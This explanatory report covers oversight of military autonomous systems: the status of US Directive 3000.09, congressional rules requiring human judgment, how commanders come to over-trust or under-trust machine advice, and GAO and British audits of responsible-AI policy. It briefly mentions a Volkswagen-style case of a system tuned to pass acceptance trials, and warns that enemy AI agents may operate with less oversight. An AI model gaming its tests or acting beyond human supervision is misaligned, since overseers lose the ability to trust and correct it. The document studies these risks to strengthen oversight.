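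Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a June 12 letter to Secretary Pete Hegseth that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing friendly troops or local civilians, leading the host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces (Gallego, 2026). The letter asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS published its article the following week.

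A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's 2023 text does not require this, and it describes how a program gets approval for weapons that select their own targets. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego about the revision because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully write human judgment into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, expected any policy to be out of date within six months, which is a reason to put the general duties in law and the technical details somewhere easier to change.

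The Senate Armed Services Committee tried something like that in June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft of the annual defense bill that would make the directive's review process law and require "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also bars AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It drew on work by Senator Mark Kelly, who aimed to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

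NOTUS objects that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like. That is a little harsh, since the bill lists required features, but those features would not stop an officer from approving targets out of habit. The proposed German tank has the same weakness. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check the weapons, but according to Liang, the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's shorter version mostly told the Pentagon to consider these issues in its own revision.

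On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the bill. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate each released a version that day. Neither version was law yet, so the June provisions on human judgment were not binding, and a program should check the final wording before relying on them.

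In late July, Just Security still described the update to the directive as pending. No replacement appears to be public as of early December, three months after the deadline, though the Pentagon could have finished one without releasing it. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest whose contents are known. An American weapons program should ask the under secretary for policy's office in writing which version applies to it, and file the answer with the assurance case. If the new rules turn out to be looser, the program would be wise to keep testing to the 2023 standard, because the commander will answer for the weapon under either version.

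## Measure the commander's trust and correct it

Approval establishes what a machine can do under stated conditions, but a commander decides how to use it based on what she believes it can do. Even with a well-tested casualty vehicle, patients can die if she sends it through smoke that blocks its sensors or leaves it parked when it could have made the trip. Trainers therefore have to compare her trust with the test results and correct it where the two do not match.

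### How trust forms

Lee and See say that people come to trust automation in three ways. They reason from evidence, such as a report of 3,000 dry journeys without a serious failure. They rely on category or reputation, as when a commander assumes that any certified vehicle is safe. They also respond emotionally, for example with unease after a near miss. Lee and See think that emotion influences reasoning more than reasoning influences emotion, so a test report may do little to reassure a commander who has watched the vehicle drive into a ditch. Rumor also affects trust. In one experiment they cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect.

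Trust also depends on use. A commander who distrusts the vehicle leaves it parked and never sees it succeed, while one who trusts it slightly more sends it out and gains confidence from each success. Two commanders with almost the same first impression can therefore end up with very different levels of trust in the same machine. Early faults are harmful for this reason. When reliability started low and later improved, people still trusted and used the automation less, which is a reason not to give units an unfinished version to try.

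Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damages trust more than a large but constant one. For example, drivers can get used to a vehicle that always pulls to the left, but not to one that occasionally takes an unexpected route.

Trust also lags behind changes in the machine. A simple version of the equation that Lee and See describe is d*T*/d*t* = (*C* − *T*) ÷ τ, where *T* is the success rate the commander expects, *C* is the true rate and τ sets how slowly she learns. Suppose she closes half the gap every five missions, and a software update lowers the true rate from 95 to 75 percent. After five missions she still expects 85 percent, and after ten she expects 80. She over-trusts the vehicle throughout, although she has not been careless. The unit should tell her about the change before the first mission after the update.

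The commander's self-confidence also matters, because people tend to take over when they trust themselves more than the machine. When a car navigation aid made errors, drivers lost more trust in it in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behavior and performed exactly as well as they did.

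*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) estimated how much the robot, the person and the setting each affect trust in a robot. It combined 10 correlational and 11 experimental studies. The table gives the average results, with the number of studies in parentheses.

| Influence on trust | Correlation | Effect in experiments, in standard deviations |
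|---|---|---|
| Robot, overall | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Setting | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

Performance has the most weight, as it should. But a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in trust, and the experimental figure for performance rests on two studies. The row on attributes is more worrying, because it means a designer can raise trust considerably without making the robot any better at its job. In experiments, changing attributes such as a robot's apparent personality and how human it looks shifted trust by almost half a standard deviation.

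The row on people rests on only two experiments, so it is weak evidence that people hardly differ. Hancock and colleagues blame the shortage of studies, and their group's later update found several more factors that significantly influence trust.

### Why questionnaires and behavior disagree

In the studies that Hancock and colleagues reviewed, people almost always rated their trust once, after a single interaction. The ratings depend on the questionnaire. A widely used scale by Jian and colleagues (2000) measures trust and distrust, while one by Chancey and colleagues (2017) covers performance, process and purpose. Scores on the two are only weakly related, so a unit that switches questionnaires between exercises cannot tell whether trust has changed.

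Even a good questionnaire may not predict what people do. In research that Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to ignore the automated aids. One reason may be that people share responsibility with a human partner but feel solely responsible when they work with a machine. A heavy workload can have the opposite effect. A commander with five other tasks may accept advice she doubts because she has no time to check it.

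Surveys of future officers need the same caution. *Artificial Intelligence and US Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) reports a survey of American trainees about such systems, and *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports one of Australian trainees. Many of the Australians were reluctant to deploy alongside highly autonomous robots, which recruiters and instructors should know. But few of the trainees in either survey had probably commanded such a machine, and their answers do not show whether they would notice a wrong recommendation.

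Real behavior can be just as hard to interpret. Hancock and colleagues describe an armed robot, SWORD, that reached Iraq in 2007 but that soldiers never used in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it. A bomb-disposal unit called its robot Sergeant Talon and awarded it promotions and Purple Hearts. The soldiers who refused to use SWORD may have had better-calibrated trust, since they were responding to a real fault, while the medals don't show whether the bomb-disposal unit knew its robot's limits.

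DARPA's In the Moment program planned a measure of trust that falls between asking people for a rating and observing real use. Medical triage professionals would see a set of decisions without knowing whether a person or an algorithm had made them, then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. This keeps prejudice for or against machines out of the answer. But the choice has no consequences, and people may prefer a decision-maker who makes the same mistakes they do.

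A unit can learn more by asking a commander to predict the vehicle's performance than by asking whether she trusts it. A trainer might ask, "Out of 20 journeys through smoke, how many would the vehicle finish?" If she says 18 and testers found 11, the trainer knows that she overestimates the vehicle in smoke, and by how much. The unit should also record which recommendations she accepts, which were right, and whether she checked before deciding.

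### A hundred recommendations

Suppose the vehicle's software makes 100 recommendations during an exercise, and the trainers know afterwards that 80 were right. The numbers are invented.

| | Commander accepts | Commander rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right recommendations | 76 | 4 |
| 20 wrong recommendations | 14 | 6 |

She rejects 5 percent of the good advice and follows 70 percent of the bad. If rejecting bad advice always leads to a right decision and rejecting good advice to a wrong one, she and the machine together make 76 + 6 = 82 right decisions. Her attention has gained only two, since obeying every recommendation would have given 80.

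Even that gain depends on the commander choosing a good route whenever she rejects a bad one. If she does so only four times out of six, the total is 80, the same as if she had always obeyed. On the other hand, counting all decisions equally may undervalue her judgment. If following bad advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting good advice, always obeying causes 20 × 10 = 200 units of harm, while her decisions cause 14 × 10 + 4 = 144.

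A trainer might notice that a commander accepts 90 percent of the advice from a machine that is right 80 percent of the time, and tell her to accept less. This could easily make her decisions worse. If she cannot tell good advice from bad and accepts 80 of every 100 recommendations at random, her acceptance rate matches the machine's reliability. But on average she accepts 64 of the 80 good recommendations and rejects 4 of the 20 bad ones, so she is right only 68 times out of 100.

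General suspicion does similar harm. Suppose a stern warning leads the commander to reject 10 bad recommendations instead of 6, but also 12 good ones instead of 4. Her total of correct decisions falls from 82 to 78 (68 good recommendations accepted and 10 bad ones rejected). Good advice is four times as common as bad here, so rejecting one more percentage point of the good advice cancels out the gain from rejecting four more percentage points of the bad.

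Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate caution from the ability to tell two things apart. In the theory's standard form, a commander with these results cannot get above about 82 right decisions by becoming more or less cautious. She is already close to the best level of caution for what she can see, so a redesign would have to let her see more to raise that limit.

If she rejected 14 of the 20 bad recommendations and still accepted 76 of the good ones, the pair would be right 90 times. In the theory's terms, her ability to tell good advice from bad would have to almost double. The machine could help her achieve this by flagging doubtful advice. Suppose it flags 25 recommendations, including 15 of the wrong ones, and she accepts the rest without checking. If her checks of the flagged ones give the right decision nine times out of ten, the pair is right about 92 times. If the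 machine flags 25 at random, the pair is right only 82 or 83 times with the same number of checks, so testers need to measure how well the flags identify wrong recommendations before anyone relies on them.

Twenty wrong recommendations are also too few to judge a commander. If she follows 14 of them, the true rate at which she follows wrong recommendations could be from 46 to 88 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If she follows 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 percent. Trainers can plant errors to reach 100 faster, but frequent errors keep people alert, so she may do worse with a machine that seldom fails.

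### People who follow bad advice

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports extreme reliance on a robot in a staged fire. The robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, and did so badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm, and the robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit. All 26 participants followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed people toward a dark room with no visible exit, and most still did not leave by the door they knew.

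The group that saw the robot fail had 13 people, so the true share who would refuse to follow it could be as high as about 20 percent. Participants may also have assumed that the robot was built for emergencies, which would make following it more reasonable than it looks. The result is still alarming because in the same team's earlier experiments in virtual buildings, trust fell sharply after a single mistake. A unit that tests trust only at a desk may therefore miss how people behave in an emergency.

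Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to military decisions in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, chose whether to fire, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, and when it did, participants reversed their choice in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. The participants were civilians and the images were deliberately hard, so the figures will not transfer to trained crews, but random advice should have had no influence.

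Even trained crews can trust a system too much. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado that one battery had classified as an anti-radar missile. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had covered generic threats rather than how to identify false alarms. Over-trust was only one of several causes, since the Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working.

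Crews should not simply trust their displays less, because they can also make fatal errors when the displays are correct. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, while the ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing. Patriot crews had too little reason to question a wrong classification, whereas the *Vincennes* crew, under stress, misread or ignored correct data. Training that only warned against automation would have suited the Patriot crews but might have made the *Vincennes* crew perform worse.

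In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task and let them change their answers after seeing advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The survey compared different people at one time, so it does not prove that a short course makes a wary officer overconfident, but it is a good reason to test officers after such a course.

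In some jobs the main problem may be lack of time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because people have less time to intervene as AI identifies more targets. The testimony is a warning rather than a measurement, but simple arithmetic supports it. If software proposes 60 targets an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, one officer can check 12. If 12 of the 60 are wrong, random checks would typically catch only two or three of them. Better-calibrated trust would help the officer choose which proposals to check, but the unit would also need more officers or fewer proposals.

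### Training, confidence and practice

The best-supported remedy is to let people experience failures before they matter. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Some saw the adviser fail on rare occasions during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen failures later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the experience did not fully prevent them from following false advice.

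General education about AI seems less effective. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half could consult a language model that gave sound advice on six cases, while the other half could consult one whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9 percent and the second 73.3 percent. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but the errors still lowered the trained doctors' scores.

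Practice has to include staged failures because commanders are unlikely to see rare failures otherwise. If a vehicle fails once in 1,000 journeys, a commander who runs 100 practice journeys has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. If trainers stage ten failures in 50 journeys, she will see failures but may conclude that the vehicle fails one time in five. Trainers should tell her the real rate afterwards and, more importantly, teach her what the failures have in common. Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that air traffic controllers trusted a decision aid more appropriately after being taught when it was reliable.

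Commanders also need some practice without the machine. People, including experienced pilots, miss failures of highly reliable automation when they have other work to do. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants who took back a monitoring task for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting later failures. A casualty unit can easily spare an occasional hour for manual operation, but should schedule it when no patient is on board.

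Stated confidence can help with individual decisions, as the 25 flagged recommendations suggest. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulator approaches using an aid that advised them about icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the rest also saw its confidence change. Pilots who saw its confidence change had fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy better. But in the newer experiments on transparency, confidence estimates during the task did not improve performance, so a program has to test its own display.

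For any of this to work, the machine must accurately estimate how likely it is to be wrong. If it reports 90 percent confidence on 200 occasions, it should be right about 180 times. Testers should check this separately in smoke, in snow and under jamming, because software can be overconfident in conditions that are new to it.

The US Air Force now faces the problem on a large scale. Its former secretary Frank Kendall said that simulations and exercises will be key to building trust between operators and the service's semi-autonomous uncrewed combat aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. The evidence supports Kendall's emphasis on exercises if the exercises include failures. A run of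 smooth demonstrations would raise trust whether or not the aircraft deserved it. Comfort is also a poor goal, because a pilot should be uncomfortable when an aircraft enters conditions it handles badly.

Checking only the advice most likely to be wrong, or most harmful if it is, makes more sense than checking everything or nothing. There is a reasonable argument for accepting some over-trust, because a force that checks everything could lose to one that checks nothing. Experts quoted by Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, warn of fast and reckless enemy AI agents that may operate with less oversight. But checking less is an advantage only if the unchecked advice is good, and an enemy has a strong incentive to make it bad.

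### Repairing trust after an error

After a failure, a unit first has to decide whether the commander's trust should recover. If a loose cable stopped the vehicle and a mechanic has replaced it, her trust should return to its earlier level. If the vehicle's sensors do not work in smoke, she should keep her trust low in smoky conditions until engineers fix the fault, but she need not trust the vehicle less on clear days. Lee and See found that people can make such distinctions, since a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar but independent ones. They also report that failures from sabotage affect trust differently from hardware or software failures, so investigators should tell the commander if they suspect sabotage.

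Some researchers have tested whether robots can repair trust after making mistakes. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, had 319 people evacuate a virtual office with a robot that had already made a mistake. An apology, a promise to do better or a reason to trust the robot restored some trust if it came when the robot next asked people to follow it, but not if it came immediately after the mistake. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises after repeated errors. No strategy fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denial was the least effective.

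The timing result is useful, but an apology does not make the vehicle more reliable. Hearing "I will do better" at the edge of the same smoke could persuade a medic to repeat the mistake. At that moment, a commander needs to know what went wrong, whether it could happen again on this journey, and what engineers have changed. A message such as "Camera replaced; 50 test runs in smoke; 3 failures" gives her reason to trust the vehicle slightly more, but not completely.

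It can also be hard to reach everyone who has heard about the failure. The story of the ditch will spread through the battalion faster than the repair report, and a new commander may have heard only the story. A short demonstration for the unit, under the conditions of the original failure, would probably be more convincing than a memo. If the vehicle fails again, the unit will have evidence that its distrust was justified.

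### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about trusting machines, because people can only rely on them. Annette Baier illustrated the difference between trust and reliance in 1986 with Immanuel Kant, whose neighbors could tell the time by his daily walks. If Kant had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had promised them nothing. On this view, only someone with motives and obligations can betray trust, and a vehicle's makers and the officials who certified it have these, but the vehicle does not.

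A designer who accepts this would remove "trustworthy" from the requirements and specify failure rates and limits instead. The commander would trust people rather than the vehicle, so she would need to know who had tested it and how to reach them. This is good advice, but the designer would still need to measure her attitude toward the vehicle. People respond to machines socially even if philosophers think they shouldn't, and a commander whose attitude rests on a mistake can still send a patient into the smoke.

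In his 2020 assessment of machines under mission command, Robert Bunker similarly concluded from military doctrine that they could not meet the principle of mutual trust. The Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues follow treats such trust as running both ways between commander and subordinate. A lieutenant who trusts a colonel will carry out a strange order, assuming there is a reason for it. The casualty vehicle does not judge its commander and would behave the same way under an incompetent one.

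Engineers can still reproduce some of what mutual trust achieves. The vehicle can verify that an order comes from the commander, reject one it lacks the battery power to complete, and report when two limits conflict. These checks protect the mission from bad orders, as a frank lieutenant would. They cannot replace a lieutenant's willingness to take a risk for a respected commander, so orders to a machine must state how much risk it may take.

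In *"Trust but Verify"*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that reliance is not enough for autonomous weapons. People can trust a simple tool because it is predictable, but a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war. Soldiers would therefore need a deeper trust, like trust between people, based on understanding the weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks find that current ways of buying, training with and deploying weapons make such trust impossible, and they propose changes to all three. In their review, Cools and Maathuis describe a similar choice between seeing these weapons as tools, which need only be reliable, and seeing them as moral agents, which must meet a higher standard.

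This argument suggests that design teams should let soldiers work with the machine during development and show them its priorities as well as its success rate. A soldier who knows that the machine always puts concealment ahead of speed can predict its choice on a road it has never traveled. But soldiers could think they understand its priorities and be wrong. If nobody can predict an armed machine well enough to rely on it, it is safer to narrow its task until they can.

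Wood starts from the same unpredictability and compares people who use opaque systems to dog handlers. He lists Roff and Danks among those who treat trust too simply, which seems a little unfair, since they also distinguish two kinds of trust. He adds that trust in a system's performance can conflict with trust in its ethics. A weapon that holds fire when civilians are near may strike less reliably but more ethically. Trust also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers may find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while a unit fighting another army may trust it because it is lethal.

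This is the most practical of the proposals because armies already know how to train dog handlers. A program could certify a commander and a machine as a pair, for a particular type of mission, after they had worked through staged failures together. The questionnaire could have separate questions about reliability and restraint. A unit could take the machine away from a commander who kept following bad advice, as it would take a dog from a careless handler.

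A dog behaves much the same from one day to the next, but a software update can change a vehicle's behavior overnight without changing its appearance. After a major update, a handler's certificate should lapse until the handler and vehicle have trained together again. Vehicles running the same software also share its faults, so if one drives into a ditch in smoke, every handler in the army should hear about it that day.

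## Check whether the principles were followed

A program can have good documents for every step and still field a vehicle that does not match them. The engineers may have replaced a sensor after the tests, or the trials may have used the contractor's own staff in place of medics. An auditor checks whether people did what the documents describe, and whether that work changed the system. The auditor also finds out whether the authority that approved the vehicle knew what risks it was accepting.

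### What to ask for

The checklist covers the casualty vehicle from the choice of principles to its use in the field. GAO's accountability framework for federal agencies covers a similar span, from design to continuous monitoring.

| Step | Ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | The adopted list, with dates, definitions and the person who settles conflicts | No record of any conflict |
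| Requirements | The trace from each value to a requirement and a test | A requirement without a test |
| Limits | The written delegation, including the rules for a lost link | The vehicle's settings differ from the signed order |
| Interface | User-test records: who took part, what went wrong, what changed | Only engineers took part, or nothing changed |
| Records | The log of one real mission, chosen by the auditor | An outsider cannot tell why the vehicle left its route |
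| Approval | The assurance case, the raw test data and the doubts that officials accepted | The vehicles in service run newer software than the case covers |
| Trust | Commanders' predictions beside the test results, and the advice they took or rejected | Only satisfaction scores |
| Service | A monitoring plan with a named person and a failure rate that ends use | Nobody knows who could withdraw the vehicle |

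An auditor learns most by following a few items all the way through. For example, she could take the requirement that a warning reach the medic within 30 seconds, find the trial that tested it, and compare the radio used that day with the one in a vehicle now in service. If the current radio is a cheaper model and nobody has repeated the trial, the paperwork may be complete, but it doesn't show that this vehicle meets the requirement. She should also work backward from what the vehicle does. If it waits one minute under cover after losing its link, somebody should be able to tell her who chose one minute and why.

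The auditor should pick the items herself, because the people running a program will naturally offer their best ones. If 6 of 60 requirements have a broken trace, checking 10 at random gives her a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 20 gives her a 92 percent chance.

### Ten Pentagon projects

The best recent evidence on practice is GAO's October 14, 2026 report on how the Pentagon applies its responsible AI policy. In May 2021, the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed the department's five ethical principles and added six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice. Unlike the principles, which mostly describe the system, the tenets describe the organization that buys and uses it. A 2022 plan called the Pathway divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular offices. One of the first lines of effort the department completed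 was to have each component, such as a military service or defense agency, appoint a responsible AI lead.

GAO surveyed ten components about one AI project each, including projects on automatic target recognition and AI agents. The table lists some of GAO's findings with the tenets they relate to. The findings come from NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

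| Tenet | What it asks for | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Oversight bodies and clear policies | All ten had taken at least one step, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to |
| Warfighter trust | Training, testing, real-time monitoring and user feedback | Seven expected continuous monitoring after deployment, and three did not know |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools and risk management throughout development and purchase | Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not |
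| Requirements validation | Responsible AI in each system's requirements | Four said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets |
| Ecosystem | Cooperation with industry, universities and allies | An Air Force response complained that suppliers' models lacked transparency |
| Workforce | Enough trained people | Three of ten posts in the responsible AI division were filled |

The finding on requirements is the most serious. If a project's requirements do not reflect the tenets, its testers have no criteria for testing compliance, and an auditor has no records to trace it. The three officials who did not know about monitoring are also a concern, because approval tests do not cover later updates or new terrain.

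The six projects with known risks may not be the worst result, since those teams had at least looked for risks. It is hard to believe that the other four projects had none, unless they were at a very early stage. What the six teams did next matters more, and a count of risks does not show that.

Most of the officials had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets, and some of the projects were too new to have done much more. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The four officials whose requirements did not match the tenets therefore did not follow the advice, but they broke no rule.

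GAO also examined only ten cases, while the department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO warns that ten cases cannot show how common a problem is. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The officials were also describing their own projects, so their answers may have been more favorable than the findings of an inspection.

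According to EconoTimes, the survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025. It therefore cannot show how the January 2026 strategy, which emphasizes speed, has affected these practices.

### The office in charge

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the department's guidance on responsible AI, and the department's components carry it out. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for this work, including one for an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had filled three of them by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest while it restructured. In August 2025 the department had made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

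The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny reports that during the gap, four components ran into problems that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight system and had trouble learning what others had done. The survey overlapped with the end of this gap, so some of the poor answers may reflect a lack of help rather than indifference. Nearly four years after the Pathway appeared, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were still unfinished.

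GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council, setting out its duties and how often it meets, and act on the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations. It had carried out neither by October 22, only eight days after the report came out.

Some of these problems are old. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) work on strategy and policy found that a directive defining the office's role, due on June 1, 2022, was still a draft two years later. A related instruction and the plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy were also still drafts. Officials attributed the delays to the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff to publish policy, and said the lack of policy had caused confusion about the office's responsibilities.

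The office increased its efforts after the evaluation began and delivered the overdue plan in time for the inspector general to close that recommendation. A chartering directive for the office seems to have followed, since GAO's 2026 report cites one. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that an outside review can get late work finished. The inspector general had also intended to examine how the office buys and develops AI, but dropped that part to concentrate on policy. Both reviews cover the office in detail, but a commander will learn almost nothing from them about whether a particular machine meets the principles.

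### Named officers in Britain

The British equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It is a directive, and any action it describes with the word "must" is compulsory. Each major defense organization must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its executive board must also send a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials.

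Under British rules, when developers hand a system over to its users, the senior officer receiving it must understand and accept the risk. The users must then monitor the AI's performance and check that it is still working in the conditions it was approved for. A British official who answered "don't know" to GAO's question about monitoring would not be meeting that requirement.

American components have also appointed people to lead on responsible AI. The main difference is that the British officer's organization must account for itself every year, with evidence, to someone outside it.

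Under the directive, a project's ethical risk also determines who approves it. Organizations can approve minor and moderate risks themselves, while major risks go to a ministry-wide committee. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent under secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating is based on the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This rewards good safeguards, but it also lets an overconfident team keep the decision within its own organization. Suppose the risk of stranding a patient is severe with one radio link and moderate with two. The organization could then approve the casualty vehicle itself, even if nobody had tested the second link under jamming. An auditor should ask for the ratings with and without the safeguards, and look hardest at whichever safeguard lowered the rating.

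The main evidence on how the policy works is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of the officers' first statements. Seventeen organizations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had named an officer, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry calls its progress "formative". According to the statements, the biggest challenge is the shortage of qualified people, much as it is in the Pentagon. The senior officers do not test or certify systems, so a commander could ask them about the process but would have to ask someone else about the vehicle.

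The ministry also concludes that its governance matches the level of AI activity. This may be right, but the conclusion relies on organizations' descriptions of themselves. The number of systems reviewed, changed or stopped would be much better evidence, but the summary does not give it. The directive is also less strict than its compulsory language suggests. A cover note calls it an "aiming point" and says that teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will.

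There is little outside evidence. In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Cockburn and Farrow (2026) use a structured review of JSP 936's requirements to examine the practical difficulties of applying it. The Defence AI Centre's handbook for practitioners gives suppliers a more practical idea of what the ministry expects. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the handbook as organized broadly around the life of a system.

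### Whether a written code changes decisions

All of this assumes that written principles can influence the people who build systems. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code.

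Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from real questions on a programmers' forum or from news stories. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. As Blanchard and colleagues noted when discussing vague principles, the code made no statistically significant difference. This held for each dilemma and for both groups. Excluding the students who had barely looked at the code did not change the result.

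One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. This should concern an army, because a contractor could similarly tune a vehicle to its acceptance trials.

The experiment measured only what people said they would do, and a larger sample might have revealed a small effect. The comparison group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the study compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no ethical guidance.

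McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code of ethics, and others that found no effect. Experiments with moral reminders have replicated poorly. In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that students cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but a replication across 19 laboratories in 2018 found no such benefit.

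A 2010 meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño found less unethical behavior in organizations that enforced their codes of conduct, while having a code had no detectable effect of its own. This is a correlation, and well-run organizations may both enforce their codes better and have less misconduct for other reasons. Still, it suggests that a defense program should spend less on circulating its principles and more on checking whether they are followed.

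Concrete examples may help too. In the 2018 experiment, 19 students recognized the Volkswagen story, and none of them would write the software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more likely to agree to write it. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but it takes little effort to teach engineers about the Nimrod or the Patriot shootings alongside the principles.

### Cover or confidence

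Critics suspect that principles exist mainly to make an organization look good. Greg Wood and Malcolm Rimmer, whom McNamara and colleagues cite, argued in 2003 that codes of ethics became popular because they let organizations appear ethical. Wood and Rimmer also thought a code could be a useful starting point. The Pentagon's record gives the critics some support, because most of the posts in its responsible AI division were empty six years after it adopted its principles.

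That record could have come from neglect at least as easily as from pretense, and the department did agree to GAO's recommendations. The difference hardly matters to a commander, because the vehicle has missed the same checks either way.

Defense ministries reply that principles speed up adoption by earning users' trust, as the Pentagon argued in the Pathway. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that its directive lets teams proceed more confidently and helps suppliers understand what it requires. Neither ministry supports this with figures on the speed of adoption, but the idea is plausible.

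Suppose an army has 40 casualty vehicles and wary units use only half of them. If a two-month review raised use to 80 percent, units would use 32 vehicles instead of 20, and the army would make up the lost time a little more than five months after the review began. If the review raised use only to 55 percent, making up the lost time would take 22 months.

A superficial review could increase use of the vehicle just as much without making it any safer, so the reply to the critics holds only if somebody enforces the principles. To check this, an auditor can ask for the last project that the principles stopped, delayed or changed. If an organization with hundreds of projects cannot name one, the critics are probably right about that organization.

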